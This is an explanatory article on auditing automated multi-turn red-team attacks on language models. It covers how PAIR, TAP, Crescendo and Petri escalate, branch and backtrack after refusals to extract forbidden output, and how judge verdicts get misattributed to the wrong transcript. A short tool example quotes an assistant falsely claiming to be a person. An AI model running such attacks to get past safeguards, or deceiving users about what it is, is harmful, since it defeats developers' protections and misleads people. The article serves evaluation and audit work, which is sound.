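# Matching Verdicts to Transcripts in Red-Team Attacks That Run Many Conversations

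## Why one attack leaves many transcripts

Red teaming a language model means attacking it to find out whether it will produce output that its developers trained it to refuse. The first red-teamers did this by hand in a chat window, but much of the work is now automated. One language model writes the attacking messages, the model under test answers them, and another program scores the answers. An attack run is one execution of such a method against one model with one objective. A run can leave dozens or even hundreds of transcripts, but the summary at the end (the attack result) usually shows only one conversation with one score.

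The attacker model writes the prompts, the target model is the model under test, and the judge scores the target's answers. A judge can be another language model, a smaller classifier, or a simple rule, such as a search for stock refusal phrases. Tools use different names for these roles. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for red teaming, calls the attacker model the adversarial chat and the judge a scorer. Petri, a testing tool that Meridian Labs documents, calls the attacker model the auditor, an awkward name because "auditor" also ordinarily means a person who checks the results afterwards.

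A verdict is one stored output of a judge. It is either true or false, or a number on a scale, usually with a short written rationale. Every verdict is about a specific piece of text, its unit of judgment, which may be one response, one turn, a whole conversation or everything that happened in the run. An auditor can learn very little from a verdict without that text. Suppose a report shows a score of 0.9 above a conversation in which the target declines every request. The judge may have misread that conversation, or it may have correctly judged a different one and the tool printed the score in the wrong place. The second error is misattribution, in which a verdict is stored, displayed or reported against text other than the text it judged.

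Judges are often wrong, so auditors have good reason to check verdicts against the transcripts. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, compared six judges with the majority vote of three expert annotators on 100 prompts and responses. Agreement ranged from 66% for a fine-tuned BERT classifier to 88% for GPT-4. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, put the false positive rate of their own GPT-4 judge at 13%. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that its language-model scores did not always match the paper's definition of success, and that five attacks were redone by hand to confirm the results. Such checks require the right transcript, because a correct verdict looks like a judge's mistake when it is compared with the wrong one.

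One attack leaves many transcripts because most attempts fail, and attack methods differ considerably in what they do after a failure. These transcripts are of two kinds. A target conversation is a sequence of messages exchanged with the target under one identifier. An attacker transcript is the attacker model's own chat, including its instructions, feedback and draft prompts. The target never sees this transcript.

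### Parallel streams

Chao and colleagues published Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) in October 2023. The attacker model starts with an empty chat and instructions that contain the objective. It writes a candidate prompt P and a few sentences on how P improves on earlier candidates. The program sends P to the target, which produces a response R. The judge reads P and R and returns a score S, which is 1 if R supplies the forbidden content (a jailbreak) and 0 otherwise. The program returns P and stops if S is 1; otherwise it appends [P, R, S] to the attacker's history C, and the attacker model writes another candidate.

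The attacker model receives all of C, but the target receives only P and has no memory of earlier attempts. Every target conversation in a PAIR run therefore consists of one prompt and one response. The target responds to the successful prompt without having seen the earlier ones, but the attacker transcript is easy to misread as a negotiation in which the target refuses repeatedly and then gives way.

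In their experiments, Chao and colleagues run 30 of these loops, or streams, in parallel, each for at most three rounds, so a run makes at most 90 target queries. A run that fails throughout produces 30 attacker transcripts, 90 target conversations of one exchange each, and 90 verdicts. Successful runs stop sooner, after an average of 10 queries against the open model Vicuna and about 24 against GPT-4.

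Nothing passes from one stream to another. Each begins with an empty history, the judge scores every response, and a stream ends when it runs out of rounds. The algorithm returns one prompt, so the rest is lost unless the software logs it. Even with logs, an auditor who tries to match a stray verdict to its transcript by recognising the wording could easily pick the wrong stream. When Mehrotra and colleagues examined PAIR's output, they found that many of the first-round prompts followed nearly identical strategies, probably because every stream starts from the same history.

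### Tree search with pruning

Mehrotra and colleagues criticized PAIR for that repetition and because most of the attacker model's prompts had drifted away from the objective. Their method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), keeps PAIR's cycle of prompt, response and score, but allows several continuations of one attempt and discards the poor ones. PAIR is the special case of TAP with a single continuation and no pruning.

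Each node of the tree holds one prompt and one copy of an attacker history. With the settings in the paper, a new layer of the tree grows like this:

1. For each leaf (a node with no continuation yet), the attacker model reads the leaf's history and writes four new prompts. Each prompt becomes a child node with its own copy of that history.
2. An evaluator model checks whether each new prompt still asks for what the objective asks for. The program deletes the nodes whose prompts do not.
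3. The program sends each remaining prompt to the target, by itself. The judge scores the response from 1 to 10. Only a 10 counts as success, and it ends the run.
4. The program appends the prompt, the response and the score to the node's history. If more than ten leaves remain, it keeps the ten with the highest scores and deletes the others.

Only the attacker's conversation history is copied. The target starts afresh with every query, as in PAIR. Each copy includes the earlier verdicts, so a verdict that the judge issued once, in the first layer, can appear in the histories of four children and then sixteen grandchildren. Anyone who counts verdicts by searching the attacker transcripts for scores will count too many.

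Pruning also complicates the record because it happens twice per layer. A node deleted in step 2 has a prompt but no response or verdict, because the prompt was never sent to the target, while a node deleted in step 4 has a complete exchange and a score. A count of pruned branches therefore doesn't show how many a judge scored. The surviving histories also omit the off-topic prompts. Mehrotra and colleagues considered leaving those prompts in as a warning to the attacker model, but found that after one off-topic prompt, the next was more likely to be off-topic too.

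The paper's settings are a width of 10 (the number of leaves kept), a branching factor of 4 and a depth of 10, which multiply to the paper's ceiling of 400 target queries. Summing the queries layer by layer gives 380, because the early layers have too few nodes to fill the width. Real runs are far shorter, averaging 22.5 queries per objective against GPT-4 Turbo and 116.2 against Claude 3 Opus, the most resistant of the large commercial models tested. Without the off-topic check, the GPT-4 Turbo average rose to 55.4, so the check removes more than half of the exchanges an auditor would otherwise have to deal with.

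PyRIT includes an attack that is also called TAP but leaves different records. Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks*, a page of the PyRIT documentation, defines a multi-turn attack as one that sends more than one turn to the target, and it lists TAP among them. In PyRIT's version, each branch continues its conversation with the target from layer to layer, so the target sees the first exchange when it answers the second prompt. Branching therefore copies the target conversation as well as the attacker's chat, and a second-layer response in PyRIT replies to more text than its counterpart in the 2023 paper.

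The sample run in Microsoft's *Tree of Attacks with Pruning (Multi-Turn)* prints the attacker model's instructions, which still state that the target receives only the current prompt, not the chat history. This was true of the original TAP but is not true of a PyRIT run with several turns, so an auditor who relied on it would misunderstand what the target was responding to.

The printed report from the same sample run omits most of the tree's conversations. The run opened four branches. Three scored 1 out of 10 and one scored 10, which ended the attack after a single turn. The report prints the winning conversation in full, with its final score and the attacker's chat from that branch. The other three appear only as lines in a small drawing of the tree, each with a score but no conversation text or identifier. The sample code turned on the option to include pruned conversations, but this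 had no effect because the run pruned nothing (the report lists four nodes explored and none pruned).

Even the parameters mean slightly different things. The original tree grows from a single root, and its width only limits how many leaves survive. Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.attack.TreeOfAttacksWithPruningAttack*, the reference page for the PyRIT class, describes an attack that starts with as many branches as the width. With the default width of 3, branching factor of 2 and depth of 5, it makes no more than 27 target queries, if the first layer holds three branches and each of the four later layers holds six. In an older release, Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.orchestrator.multi_turn.pair_orchestrator* also builds PAIR as a subclass of the tree attack, so PAIR inherits the tree attack's code. An attack's name in a results file therefore doesn't reliably show what records lie behind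 it, and an auditor also needs the tool's name and version.

PAIR and TAP date from 2023 and matter here mainly as the origin of these record structures. Later tree attacks search over whole dialogues from the start. Zhou and Arel's *TEMPEST*, a 2025 workshop paper, expands the conversation breadth-first at every turn, with several new prompts that each build on what the target has partly conceded so far. Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, combine a tree of dialogues with reinforcement learning of the attacker model. In these attacks, conversations usually share openings, and most responses have similar responses in other branches.

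### Backtracking after a refusal

Crescendo needs a target that retains the conversation, because it opens with harmless questions and escalates by referring back to the target's own answers. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), who designed the attack in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, first tried it by hand. When a model refused a question, they edited and resubmitted it, or started a new chat if the interface didn't allow editing. Their automated version does much the same in code.

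The program keeps separate histories for the target and the attacker model, and empties both at the start of each run. In every round, the attacker model writes the next question and a summary of the target's last answer. The program adds the question to both histories, and the target answers it using its full history. A refusal judge then checks the answer. If the target refused or a content filter intervened, the program erases the question from the target's history, keeps it in the attacker's history marked with the outcome, and moves on to the next round. If the answer passes the refusal check, the program adds it to the target's history, another judge scores it, and the attacker model receives the score and the summary.

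The target's history thus ends up showing only cooperative answers, even if the target refused half the questions. An auditor who reads only that history would badly underestimate how much the target resisted. The attacker's history shows the failures, but only as refused questions. In the published algorithm, neither history includes the wording of a refusal, beyond whatever the attacker model's summary preserves.

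One answer can also receive several verdicts. The refusal judge gives one, and the main judge returns a success flag, a percentage and an explanation. A secondary judge then reads that explanation to check the main judge's verdict, and can reverse it. Russinovich and colleagues added the secondary judge because GPT-4 sometimes wrote that a response had completed the task but still didn't mark it as a success, on the ground that doing so would breach its safety rules. An answer that stays in the conversation therefore gets three judge outputs, while a refused answer gets only the refusal judge's.

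Russinovich and colleagues set ten rounds per run and ten independent runs per task. In their printed algorithm a refused question uses up a round, so there are at most ten target queries per run and 100 per task. (They also limit the attacker model to ten rephrasings, which can never take effect in a ten-round run.) The prose describes a cycle that continues until the attack succeeds, but the printed loop has no exit on success. A literal implementation would keep collecting verdicts after the attack succeeds, and the last verdict in a run might well be a failure.

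PyRIT's own version of Crescendo keeps more records. According to Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.executor.attack.multi_turn.crescendo*, when the target refuses, the program copies the target conversation without its last turn, gives the copy a new identifier and continues there. The old conversation stays in storage, including the refusal, with the label "pruned". The attacker model's chat keeps the same identifier throughout.

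PyRIT limits a run to ten turns by default and allows ten backtracks. A refused turn doesn't count towards the turn limit if PyRIT backtracks from it, so one run can send 20 queries to the target. Such a run leaves eleven target conversations and one attacker transcript. Ten of the eleven conversations end in a refusal or a blocked answer, and before that point each is identical to the start of the conversation that replaced it. After the ten backtracks are used up, further refusals stay in the current conversation, count towards the turn limit and go to the success judge like any other answer.

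In the source code, when the target refuses, Crescendo rewinds the target conversation and leaves the attacker's memory intact. Microsoft's overview page instead describes it as backtracking the adversarial model's memory. The code is the more reliable source for what a run leaves behind, and an auditor who follows the overview page could look in the wrong place.

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* used PyRIT to run 20 Crescendo attacks for each pair of model and objective, allowing ten turns and ten backtracks per attack. If its version of PyRIT kept records as the source code above does, each pair could leave 220 target conversations. The paper reports that 54.2% of the automated attacks on a model with a defence called circuit breakers were still scored as successful. To check that figure, somebody would have to find the right transcript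 for each attack among a very large number of them.

### Rollback by the attacker model

In Petri the attacker model decides when to backtrack, whereas in Crescendo a refusal triggers it. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes an audit that starts from a seed instruction, a short text setting out the scenario. The attacker model plans the scenario, prepares a system message and any simulated tools, and sends an opening user message. The target replies, and the two alternate until the attacker model ends the conversation or the audit reaches `max_turns`. Because that limit is configurable, the maximum number of target queries has to come from the audit's log.

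At any point the attacker model can roll the conversation back to an earlier checkpoint. This removes everything after the checkpoint from the target's state, but the attacker model keeps the full history, including the abandoned branch, and can use it to try a different approach from the same checkpoint. One of the example seeds includes an instruction to use rollback liberally whenever the target declines or gives a lukewarm response.

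Petri judges each audit once, after the conversation has ended. The judge receives the complete transcript with every message numbered. If there were rollbacks, it receives a flattened timeline, which joins the alternative branches into one sequence and marks the branch points. For each dimension in a list, such as sycophancy, the judge returns a score from 1 to 10 and a justification that cites message numbers. Abandoned branches therefore count as evidence but get no verdicts of their own, so an audit with five branches has as many scores as an audit with one. Some dimensions rate the audit rather than the target, such as whether the attacker model carried out a valid scenario or how realistic the setup looks. Meridian Labs recommends checking these scores before trusting the rest.

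The tool's worked example shows why branch points matter. The attacker model plays a user in the early stages of a manic episode who wants to empty a savings account that night and drive to Nevada. If the target responds with a firm warning, the attacker model can roll back, leave out the savings and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip. In the sample judgment, the target scores 6 for sycophancy because it helped once the framing softened, despite warning signs in the original message. But if the attacker model rolled back past that message, the warning signs were missing from the branch where the target helped. The score would then rest on two branches, and no single conversation in the run would contain both the warning signs and the help.

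### A running example

A small invented run illustrates these problems. It is a PyRIT-type tree attack, in which target conversations continue from one layer to the next. The width and branching factor are both 2. The judge scores each response from 0 to 1, and 0.8 or more counts as success.

The attack opens two target conversations, T1 and T2. It sends one prompt in each and gets one response. The judge gives 0.3 to the response in T1 and 0.5 to the response in T2. Neither score reaches the threshold, so the attack branches. It copies T1 to make T1b and T2 to make T2b, and it copies the two attacker transcripts in the same way. There are now four target conversations, though the target has answered only twice.

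The attacker model then writes a second prompt for each of the four branches. The prompt for T2b is off-topic, so the attack prunes that branch without sending the prompt. It sends the other three. The judge gives 0.2 to the new response in T1, 0.9 to the one in T1b and 0.4 to the one in T2. The 0.9 passes the threshold, so the run ends in success.

| Target conversation | First exchange | Second exchange |
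|---|---|---|
| T1 | scored 0.3 | scored 0.2 |
| T1b | copy of T1's first exchange, no new score | scored 0.9 |
| T2 | scored 0.5 | scored 0.4 |
| T2b | copy of T2's first exchange, no new score | none (prompt never sent) |

The run leaves four target conversations, four attacker transcripts, five verdicts and one attack result. The attack result records a success and points to T1b, the branch with the best score. The decision that T2b's prompt was off-topic is not one of the five verdicts, because it was about the attacker model's draft, not a response from the target. That draft exists only in T2b's attacker transcript.

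The target answered five times, and the judge issued one verdict for each answer. The four target conversations contain seven exchanges because two are copies. An export that lists a score beside each response will therefore have two gaps, unless the software has filled them somehow. T2b looks like an ordinary short conversation, but everything the target says in it also appears in T2.

The original TAP, running a search of the same shape, would have left five target conversations with one exchange each, none of them copied from another. The target would have received the prompt that scored 0.9 with no earlier exchange in view, and might well have answered differently. In the PyRIT-type run, the 0.9 is the score for a response the target gave after reading T1's opening exchange. The judge scored that opening exchange only once, giving it 0.3 before T1b existed.

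## What the judge reads and what its verdict covers

In the invented run, the judge read and scored one response at a time, so it was obvious which text each verdict covered. With real judges, this is often less clear. A program assembles the text the judge reads, which may be shorter or longer than the stored transcript, or otherwise different from it. The link between a verdict and the text it covers can therefore be lost before any software stores the verdict.

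The text a judge reads can also differ from the text it scores. A judge may read ten turns but score only the tenth, with the first nine as context. If a log shows only that the judge received the whole conversation, an auditor can't tell whether a high score applies to the last answer, an earlier one or the conversation as a whole.

### Units of judgment

Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between The Lines*, describe the options unusually clearly, although their subject is legal training. They built a simulated witness for lawyers to question, and they used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge its answers. Their code has three versions of the judge:

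- `judge_single_response` receives one question and one reply, and scores that reply on its own.
- `judge_turn_sequence` receives the whole exchange and returns one judgment for all of it.
- `judge_turn_sequence_per_turn` receives the whole exchange and returns a separate judgment for each turn.

The two sequence judges read the same dialogue, so the dialogue alone would not show which one ran. They also fail differently. The pipeline calls the judge once per sequence and does not retry malformed output, so one malformed reply from the per-turn judge loses the verdicts for every turn in that sequence.

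The judge's prompt for one test labels it "AC2", a name left over from development, but Vetticaden and colleagues report that test as AC1 and use AC2 for another. They disclose this, but an auditor who searched the judge prompts for AC2 could easily end up with verdicts from the wrong test.

An attack with branches adds a fourth unit, the whole run. Suppose an auditor re-judges the finished run from the running example, in which the target gave five distinct responses across four conversations. The number of verdicts depends on the unit:

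| Unit of judgment | Verdicts | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Last response of each conversation | 4 | Every response except the opening one in T1 |
| Each turn | 7 | Every response, with both opening responses judged twice |
| Whole conversation | 4 | Every response, with both opening responses feeding two verdicts |
| Whole run | 1 | All four conversations together |

During the attack itself the judge issued five verdicts, which matches none of these counts.

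### The last turn or every turn

In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) measured how much a conversation's verdict can depend on which turn a judge evaluates. They tested opinions rather than jailbreaks, with one model playing a user who pressed an assistant about a contested topic for five turns. The judge read the full transcript but classified only the assistant's final response, as agreeing with a claim, disagreeing, staying neutral or refusing.

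For 300 of these conversations, the researchers also had the judge classify the response at every turn, given the transcript up to that turn. Of the 289 conversations with five valid verdicts, only 31.5% kept the same verdict throughout, so in the other 68.5% the final-turn verdict was wrong for at least one earlier turn. In 26.6% the assistant went from neutral or refusing to agreeing with the claim, and in another 22.5% it went from neutral or refusing to disagreeing. Some of these changes are noise from the judge, but probably not most, since the same judge repeated 92% of its final-turn verdicts when the researchers reworded its prompt. The exact rate may not carry over to jailbreaks, but multi-turn attacks also work by escalation, so I expect final-turn verdicts to differ from earlier ones often there too.

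Nogueira and colleagues define the verdict "refusal" to mean that the assistant "consistently declined to engage". That definition describes a whole conversation, but the judge is instructed to apply the label to one response. If an assistant answered four times and then declined, the judge could return a refusal verdict even though the assistant did not consistently decline.

Per-turn verdicts also differ in how much of the conversation the judge had read. Nogueira and colleagues' judge classified turn 2 without reading turns 3 to 5, while the per-turn judge for the simulated witness had read the whole conversation. In an attack like Crescendo, which opens with harmless questions, a judge that has read the later turns might well score the opening answers more severely. Scores of 0.6 for turn 2 from two different tools may therefore not be comparable.

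*SEMA-Auto* (2026) defends scoring only the final turn. If success at any turn counts, each attack gets several chances, and an attacker with no turn limit could keep asking until something worked by luck. With a limit of N turns, the fair comparison is a single-turn attacker with N attempts. Final-turn scoring gives every attacker one attempt. However, an attack that obtains harmful content at turn 3 and meets a refusal at turn 5 is scored as a failure. *SEMA-Auto* accepts this, describing such cases as jailbreaks the attacker "did not know it had". That is reasonable for comparing attackers, but an auditor who wants to know what the target disclosed can't assume that a transcript scored as a failure contains no harmful content.

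The distinction matters less in some tools. In PyRIT, a true score immediately ends a multi-turn attack, so the last response in a successful conversation is normally the one that succeeded (Microsoft, 2026). Even then, a single response may refuse the final request and still supply useful intermediate information, according to *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks.

One judge call can cover several units. In *Visual Exclusivity Attacks* (2026), a paper on attacking models that read images, the judge is prompted to return a success score for the final response, a list of scores for the individual turns, and a flag for whether the whole conversation has drifted from the goal, but only one brief rationale. If that rationale mentions a partial disclosure, a reader may have to guess which score it explains.

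### One message in, a whole conversation scored

PyRIT has a scorer whose input is much larger than the message a caller gives it. As Microsoft's *Combining & Stacking Scorers* explains, the function `create_conversation_scorer()` wraps an ordinary scorer so that it evaluates a conversation. It works in four steps:

1. The caller passes in any one message from the conversation.
2. The scorer reads the conversation identifier on that message.
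3. It uses the identifier to fetch the full history from PyRIT's memory.
4. It joins the history into one text, which the wrapped scorer then evaluates.

Microsoft's *pyrit.score.ConversationScorer* gives the reason for this design: some harms, such as persuasion or deception, emerge only over many messages.

In an example from PyRIT's documentation, a user asks whether the assistant is an AI, the assistant claims to be a person named Sam, the user asks for honesty, and the assistant admits that it is an AI. The wrapped scorer searches for the phrase "I am AI". Although the code passes in the user's opening question, the scorer returns true because the phrase occurs in the fourth message. If a report printed that verdict beside the opening question, it would look like an obvious mistake.

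The wrapped scorer also has the same type as the original, so the type doesn't show whether a score covers a message or a conversation. A phrase search over the joined history doesn't identify who wrote the phrase, so it would presumably return true if the user had written it. The history also includes only the messages under one identifier. In the running example, a conversation score for T1b would cover T1b's two exchanges, including the one copied from T1, but not the second exchange in T1.

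The evidence for a scorer's accuracy may not apply to long conversations either. Microsoft's team checked PyRIT's scorers against several hundred prompt-response pairs that people had graded. That comparison shows how well a scorer judges one exchange, but it is weaker evidence of how well the same scorer judges twenty messages joined together.

A score for a whole conversation may cover only part of it. TruLens is a tool for evaluating language-model applications, and its guide *Conversation Evaluation* describes a score that covers all the turns recorded in one session of the program. If the application later reuses the same conversation identifier in a new session, TruLens starts a separate evaluation and does not reload the earlier turns. Two scores can therefore share an identifier but cover different turns. TruLens attaches each score to the latest turn it covers and leaves the earlier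 rows empty, so a reader could mistake it for a score of that turn alone.

### Petri's flattened timeline

Petri's judge reads a whole run as one flattened timeline with branch markers. Message numbers let the judge cite each message unambiguously, but the order of messages in the timeline may differ from the order in which the target saw them.

Suppose an audit produces messages 1 to 6, the attacker model rolls back to message 2, and the conversation continues with messages 7 to 10. When the target wrote message 8, its context contained only messages 1, 2 and 7. In the flattened timeline, message 8 comes after message 6, and only the branch marker shows that messages 3 to 6 were missing from the target's context. A judge that overlooked the marker might report that the target contradicted a statement it had never made in that branch. An auditor checking the verdict has to reconstruct the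 path to each cited message before deciding whether the criticism is fair.

In the original Petri, a transcript file holds separate views for the attacker model, the target and the judge, plus a combined view. A user can extract the target's final history from this file, with rollbacks applied, or an "add-only" history that keeps the abandoned messages and marks the rollbacks. Petri can also return one list of messages per branch. If the judge penalised something in an abandoned branch, an auditor who read only the final history would not see it.

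Current versions also differ from one another. Meridian Labs lists improved branching behaviour "for both judge and viewer" among the changes in version 3.0.9, so audits from before and after that release may not have presented branches to the judge in the same way. Version 3.0.8 added the seed instructions to the target's timeline as well as the attacker's. The target never receives those instructions during an audit, so their presence in its timeline does not mean it knew about the test. According to Meridian Labs' *inspect_petri*, rollback is on by default, so an auditor should expect branches unless the settings rule them out.

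### Inputs that leave things out or add them

Some judges read only one side of the conversation. Mastra, a framework for building AI agents, has a multi-turn judge that receives a numbered list of the assistant's messages and none of the user's. It skips turns that contain no text, such as those with only tool calls. If the messages are numbered after this skipping, the judge's message 3 could be the assistant's fifth turn. The judge also can't see what the assistant was replying to, and a bare "yes" could be harmless or a serious failure depending on the question.

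The judge in LangWatch, a testing tool for agents, receives the user, assistant and tool messages and a digest of the program's execution traces. A verdict might therefore rest on a software event that doesn't appear in the chat transcript. LangWatch also lets users set a minimum number of turns. Until the conversation reaches that minimum, the judge returns "continue" without calling a language model, so that output is not evidence that a model read the conversation and found nothing wrong.

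A limit on how much text the judge reads can cut off the statement being tested. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) tests whether models adopt false statements that an attacker plants in a conversation. Each standard session has fifteen turns, and the false statement enters at turn 5. The judge reads only the last 15,000 characters of the conversation. When it scores turn 15, that includes turn 5 only if turns 5 to 15 average less than about 1,360 characters each. A few long answers would exclude the planted statement from the judge's input, although the saved transcript would still contain it.

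In the same study, the judge's input differs from the transcript in two other ways. Four of the tested defences transform the prompt before the target receives it, but the judge reads the original. In some sessions of three or four turns, the judge sees only the false premise and the target's output. Giovanny and colleagues disclose all this and argue that the premise and output are enough to decide whether the target adopted the statement. That seems right for this narrow question, and two human annotators agreed with the judge on at least 95% of the 440 turns they checked. The premise and output would be a poor basis for judging how the target behaved over the whole session.

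Sometimes a response has two versions. In *ACEA* (2026), a system that pits an attacking model against a defending one, the defence can block an answer before it reaches the user. The judge reports a raw harm score for the unfiltered answer and a filtered score for what the user would have seen. An auditor with only the delivered text could therefore find a high raw score beside a harmless block message, even though both are accurate. For some tests, *ACEA* uses a text match instead of interpretation to decide the outcome. The tester declares in advance which strings would count as evidence, and the program saves the matching string with the round.

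### Blaming the target for the attacker's words

Judges usually need to see the attacker's prompt. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a benchmark for judges of harmful output, counts a response as harmful only if some of its content is unsafe and also addresses the harmful prompt, among other conditions. But a judge that sees the prompt may base its verdict on the prompt instead of the response. The benchmark's definition also applies to specific content within the response, so a verdict may cover only a sentence or two.

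*SoK* (2025), a systematic comparison of attacks and defences, measured how much the prompt shown to the judge can affect its verdict. It took saved outputs from an attack that turns a harmful query into a different-looking request, and judged each output twice with the judge from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. The judge marked between 3% and 18% of the outputs as harmful when it was shown the original query, and between 83% and 94% of the same outputs when it was shown the attacker's full prompt.

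A second judge, which saw only the output, fell in between. Of the 97 outputs in the set that used GPT-5.2 as the assistant model, the HarmBench judge flagged 90 when it saw the attacker's prompt and 6 when it saw the original query, while the output-only judge flagged 42. The reported overlaps imply that all 42 were among the 90. In the other 48 cases, the HarmBench judge may have blamed the target for the attacker's words, but the output-only judge can also be wrong, for example by missing harm that is apparent only alongside the request. Showing the judge the original query can cause a different error, because an output that answers the rewritten request may look irrelevant to the original. For an auditor, a log entry that names the judge and the response is therefore incomplete without the prompt text the judge saw.

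A simpler version of this error occurred in promptfoo, an open-source testing tool. Its graders are language models that receive the target's answer in a section labelled "Output" and the grading criteria in one labelled "Rubric". For red-team tests, the rubric also contains the attack prompt as context. In December 2025, the contributor yash2998chhabria (2025) reported in a pull request that graders sometimes evaluated this prompt instead of the answer, especially in steganographic attacks, which hide harmful content in innocent-looking text. The target could refuse correctly and still fail the test because the grader had found the harmful content in the attacker's message.

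The proposed fix was a separate grading prompt for red-team tests. It tells the grader to evaluate only the output, treat the rubric as context, and refer to the output in its written reason. According to yash2998chhabria, the fix covers more than 70 graders. An early version changed promptfoo's general grading prompt, but a reviewer asked for the change to apply only to red teaming.

However, the new instructions applied only to grading on the user's own machine. Promptfoo can also grade through its cloud service, which could not use them because it did not accept custom prompts. The contributor left a note that the cloud version needed the same update. Two runs with the same version of promptfoo could therefore have used different grading instructions.

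There is also little evidence of how well the new wording works. The new tests use prewritten grader replies, as an automated code reviewer pointed out, so they check that the software passes text correctly but not that a real grader follows the instruction. The pull request reports one live test with a 60% pass rate, but no comparison with the old prompt on the same answers.

According to Promptfoo's *About the Grader*, a reviewer can read the grader's reasoning, change a pass to a fail and edit the score, so a displayed verdict may be a person's correction. The grader's scale runs the opposite way from the one in the running example, with 0 meaning a complete jailbreak and 1 meaning that the target passed.

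Prefilled text creates a similar risk. Petri lets the attacker model prefill the target's message by writing the start of an answer, which the target then continues. Those words appear under the target's role although the target did not choose them. In its account of the judge, Meridian Labs does not say whether the numbered transcript marks them. Prefill is off by default, and the audit's settings show whether it was turned on. If it was, an auditor needs to separate the prefilled words from the continuation before blaming the target for either.

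### How well judges locate a fault

Even when given the right text, a judge may notice that something went wrong but point to the wrong place. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this problem. Each item is a pair of conversations about the same reference documents. One conversation has a single flaw in a single turn, such as a contradiction of an earlier answer or an unnecessary refusal. The judge gets credit only if it correctly names the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw, since it can pick the better conversation for the wrong reason.

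Tang and colleagues generated 1,200 pairs in machine learning, biomedicine and finance, of which 652 remained after automated checks, a partial human audit and the removal of uninformative or suspiciously hard pairs. They tested 21 judges and rated them with the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each judgment as a match between a judge and a conversation pair. If the judge has strength θ_j and the pair has difficulty θ_q, the probability of a fully correct answer is θ_j / (θ_j + θ_q). The ratings are on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

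The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an Elo rating of 1,959, and the weakest, gpt-oss-20b, had 762. Under the Elo model, that gap multiplies the odds of a correct answer by nearly a thousand, so a pair that gpt-oss-20b gets right 1% of the time is one that Gemini 3.1 Pro gets right about 91% of the time. The choice of judge therefore matters a lot, though Elo ratings are relative and don't show how often either judge names the correct turn overall. The ranking hardly changed when Tang and colleagues required only the right conversation and turn, not the type of flaw.

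Tang and colleagues rewrote the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 in four ways, including adding decision rules and asking for step-by-step reasoning, but none of the rewrites brought it up to the accuracy of the older Opus 4.6. This is only one model on one task, but it is a reason for caution about fixes like promptfoo's, which depend on the grader following an extra instruction.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied the related task of finding the step at which an AI agent's run went wrong. One test used 311 runs of an agent that plays text games. Each run had 30 steps and one deliberately inserted error. Without special training, GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 58.8% of the runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. All three did far better than guessing, which would succeed about 3% of the time, but each still misplaced more than two in five errors. Stronger models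 are now available and may do better.

Xu and Gao trained two small judges on the benchmark's own labels, and both scored between 99.7% and 100% by learning a shortcut. The method of inserting errors left no written reasoning after the faulty step, so choosing the last step with reasoning gave the right answer in 310 of the 311 runs. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps without moving the error, the trained judges lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost at most 9.

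Red-team records may contain a similar shortcut. If an attack stops as soon as it succeeds, the harmful answer is nearly always the last one, and a judge that always picked the last turn would look accurate without locating anything. It would do much worse on a flattened timeline with several branches, or on a conversation that continued after the first success. A fair test of whether a judge can locate faults in attack transcripts would have to include such cases.

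Naming the right speaker is also difficult, at least when there are several. Xu and Gao also used Aegis, a benchmark of 600 conversations among multiple agents in which the judge has to name every agent at fault. GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set in 20.7% of them. On a measure that gives partial credit, it did about as well as a rule that blamed every agent. Most red-team conversations have only two speakers, which should make the task easier, but the result is still a reason not to trust the names and message numbers in a judge's rationale. They can help an auditor decide where to start reading, but the auditor still has to read the cited message, check who wrote it, and look at what the target had seen by then.

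## How tools store the link between a verdict and a conversation

The software that runs the attack has to supply the link between a verdict and its text, because a judge can be wrong about which message it is describing. PyRIT stores this link as identifiers in a database. Petri 2 wrote every change to a conversation into an event log. Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), arranges the events of a run in a tree. The running example can be stored in each of these designs, though some of them change its structure.

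R1 to R5 are the five responses, and P1 to P5 are the prompts that produced them, in the same order.

| Response | Where the target gave it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | T1, first exchange | 0.3 |
| R2 | T2, first exchange | 0.5 |
| R3 | T1, second exchange | 0.2 |
| R4 | T1b, second exchange | 0.9 |
| R5 | T2, second exchange | 0.4 |

The attacker transcripts are A1, A1b, A2 and A2b, one for each target conversation.

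### Identifiers in a database

The smallest unit PyRIT stores is a message piece. A text message has one piece, while an image with a caption has two. According to Microsoft, every piece has its own identifier, the identifier of its conversation, a role, and a sequence number that gives its place in the conversation. A score's `message_piece_id` field identifies the piece it belongs to, but the score has no conversation identifier.

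Finding the conversation behind a score therefore takes two lookups. In the running example, the first follows the 0.9 score to the piece that contains R4, and that piece has the identifier T1b. The second finds all the pieces marked T1b, and sorting them by sequence number rebuilds the conversation.

The attack result identifies one main conversation, which Microsoft defines as the one that produced the result. The result also includes the last response, the last score, an outcome and a set of related conversations, each with a type. In the running example, the main conversation is T1b, the last response is R4 and the last score is 0.9.

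These links go in one direction, from the attack result to its conversations. Message pieces and scores don't contain a reference to the attack result they came from. An auditor who finds a stray score of 0.4 can easily trace it to R5 and T2, but then has to find the run that T2 belongs to. PyRIT's `includes_conversation()` method can be used for this, checking one attack result at a time.

Other methods return lists of conversation identifiers:

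- `get_all_conversation_ids()` returns the main conversation and every related one.
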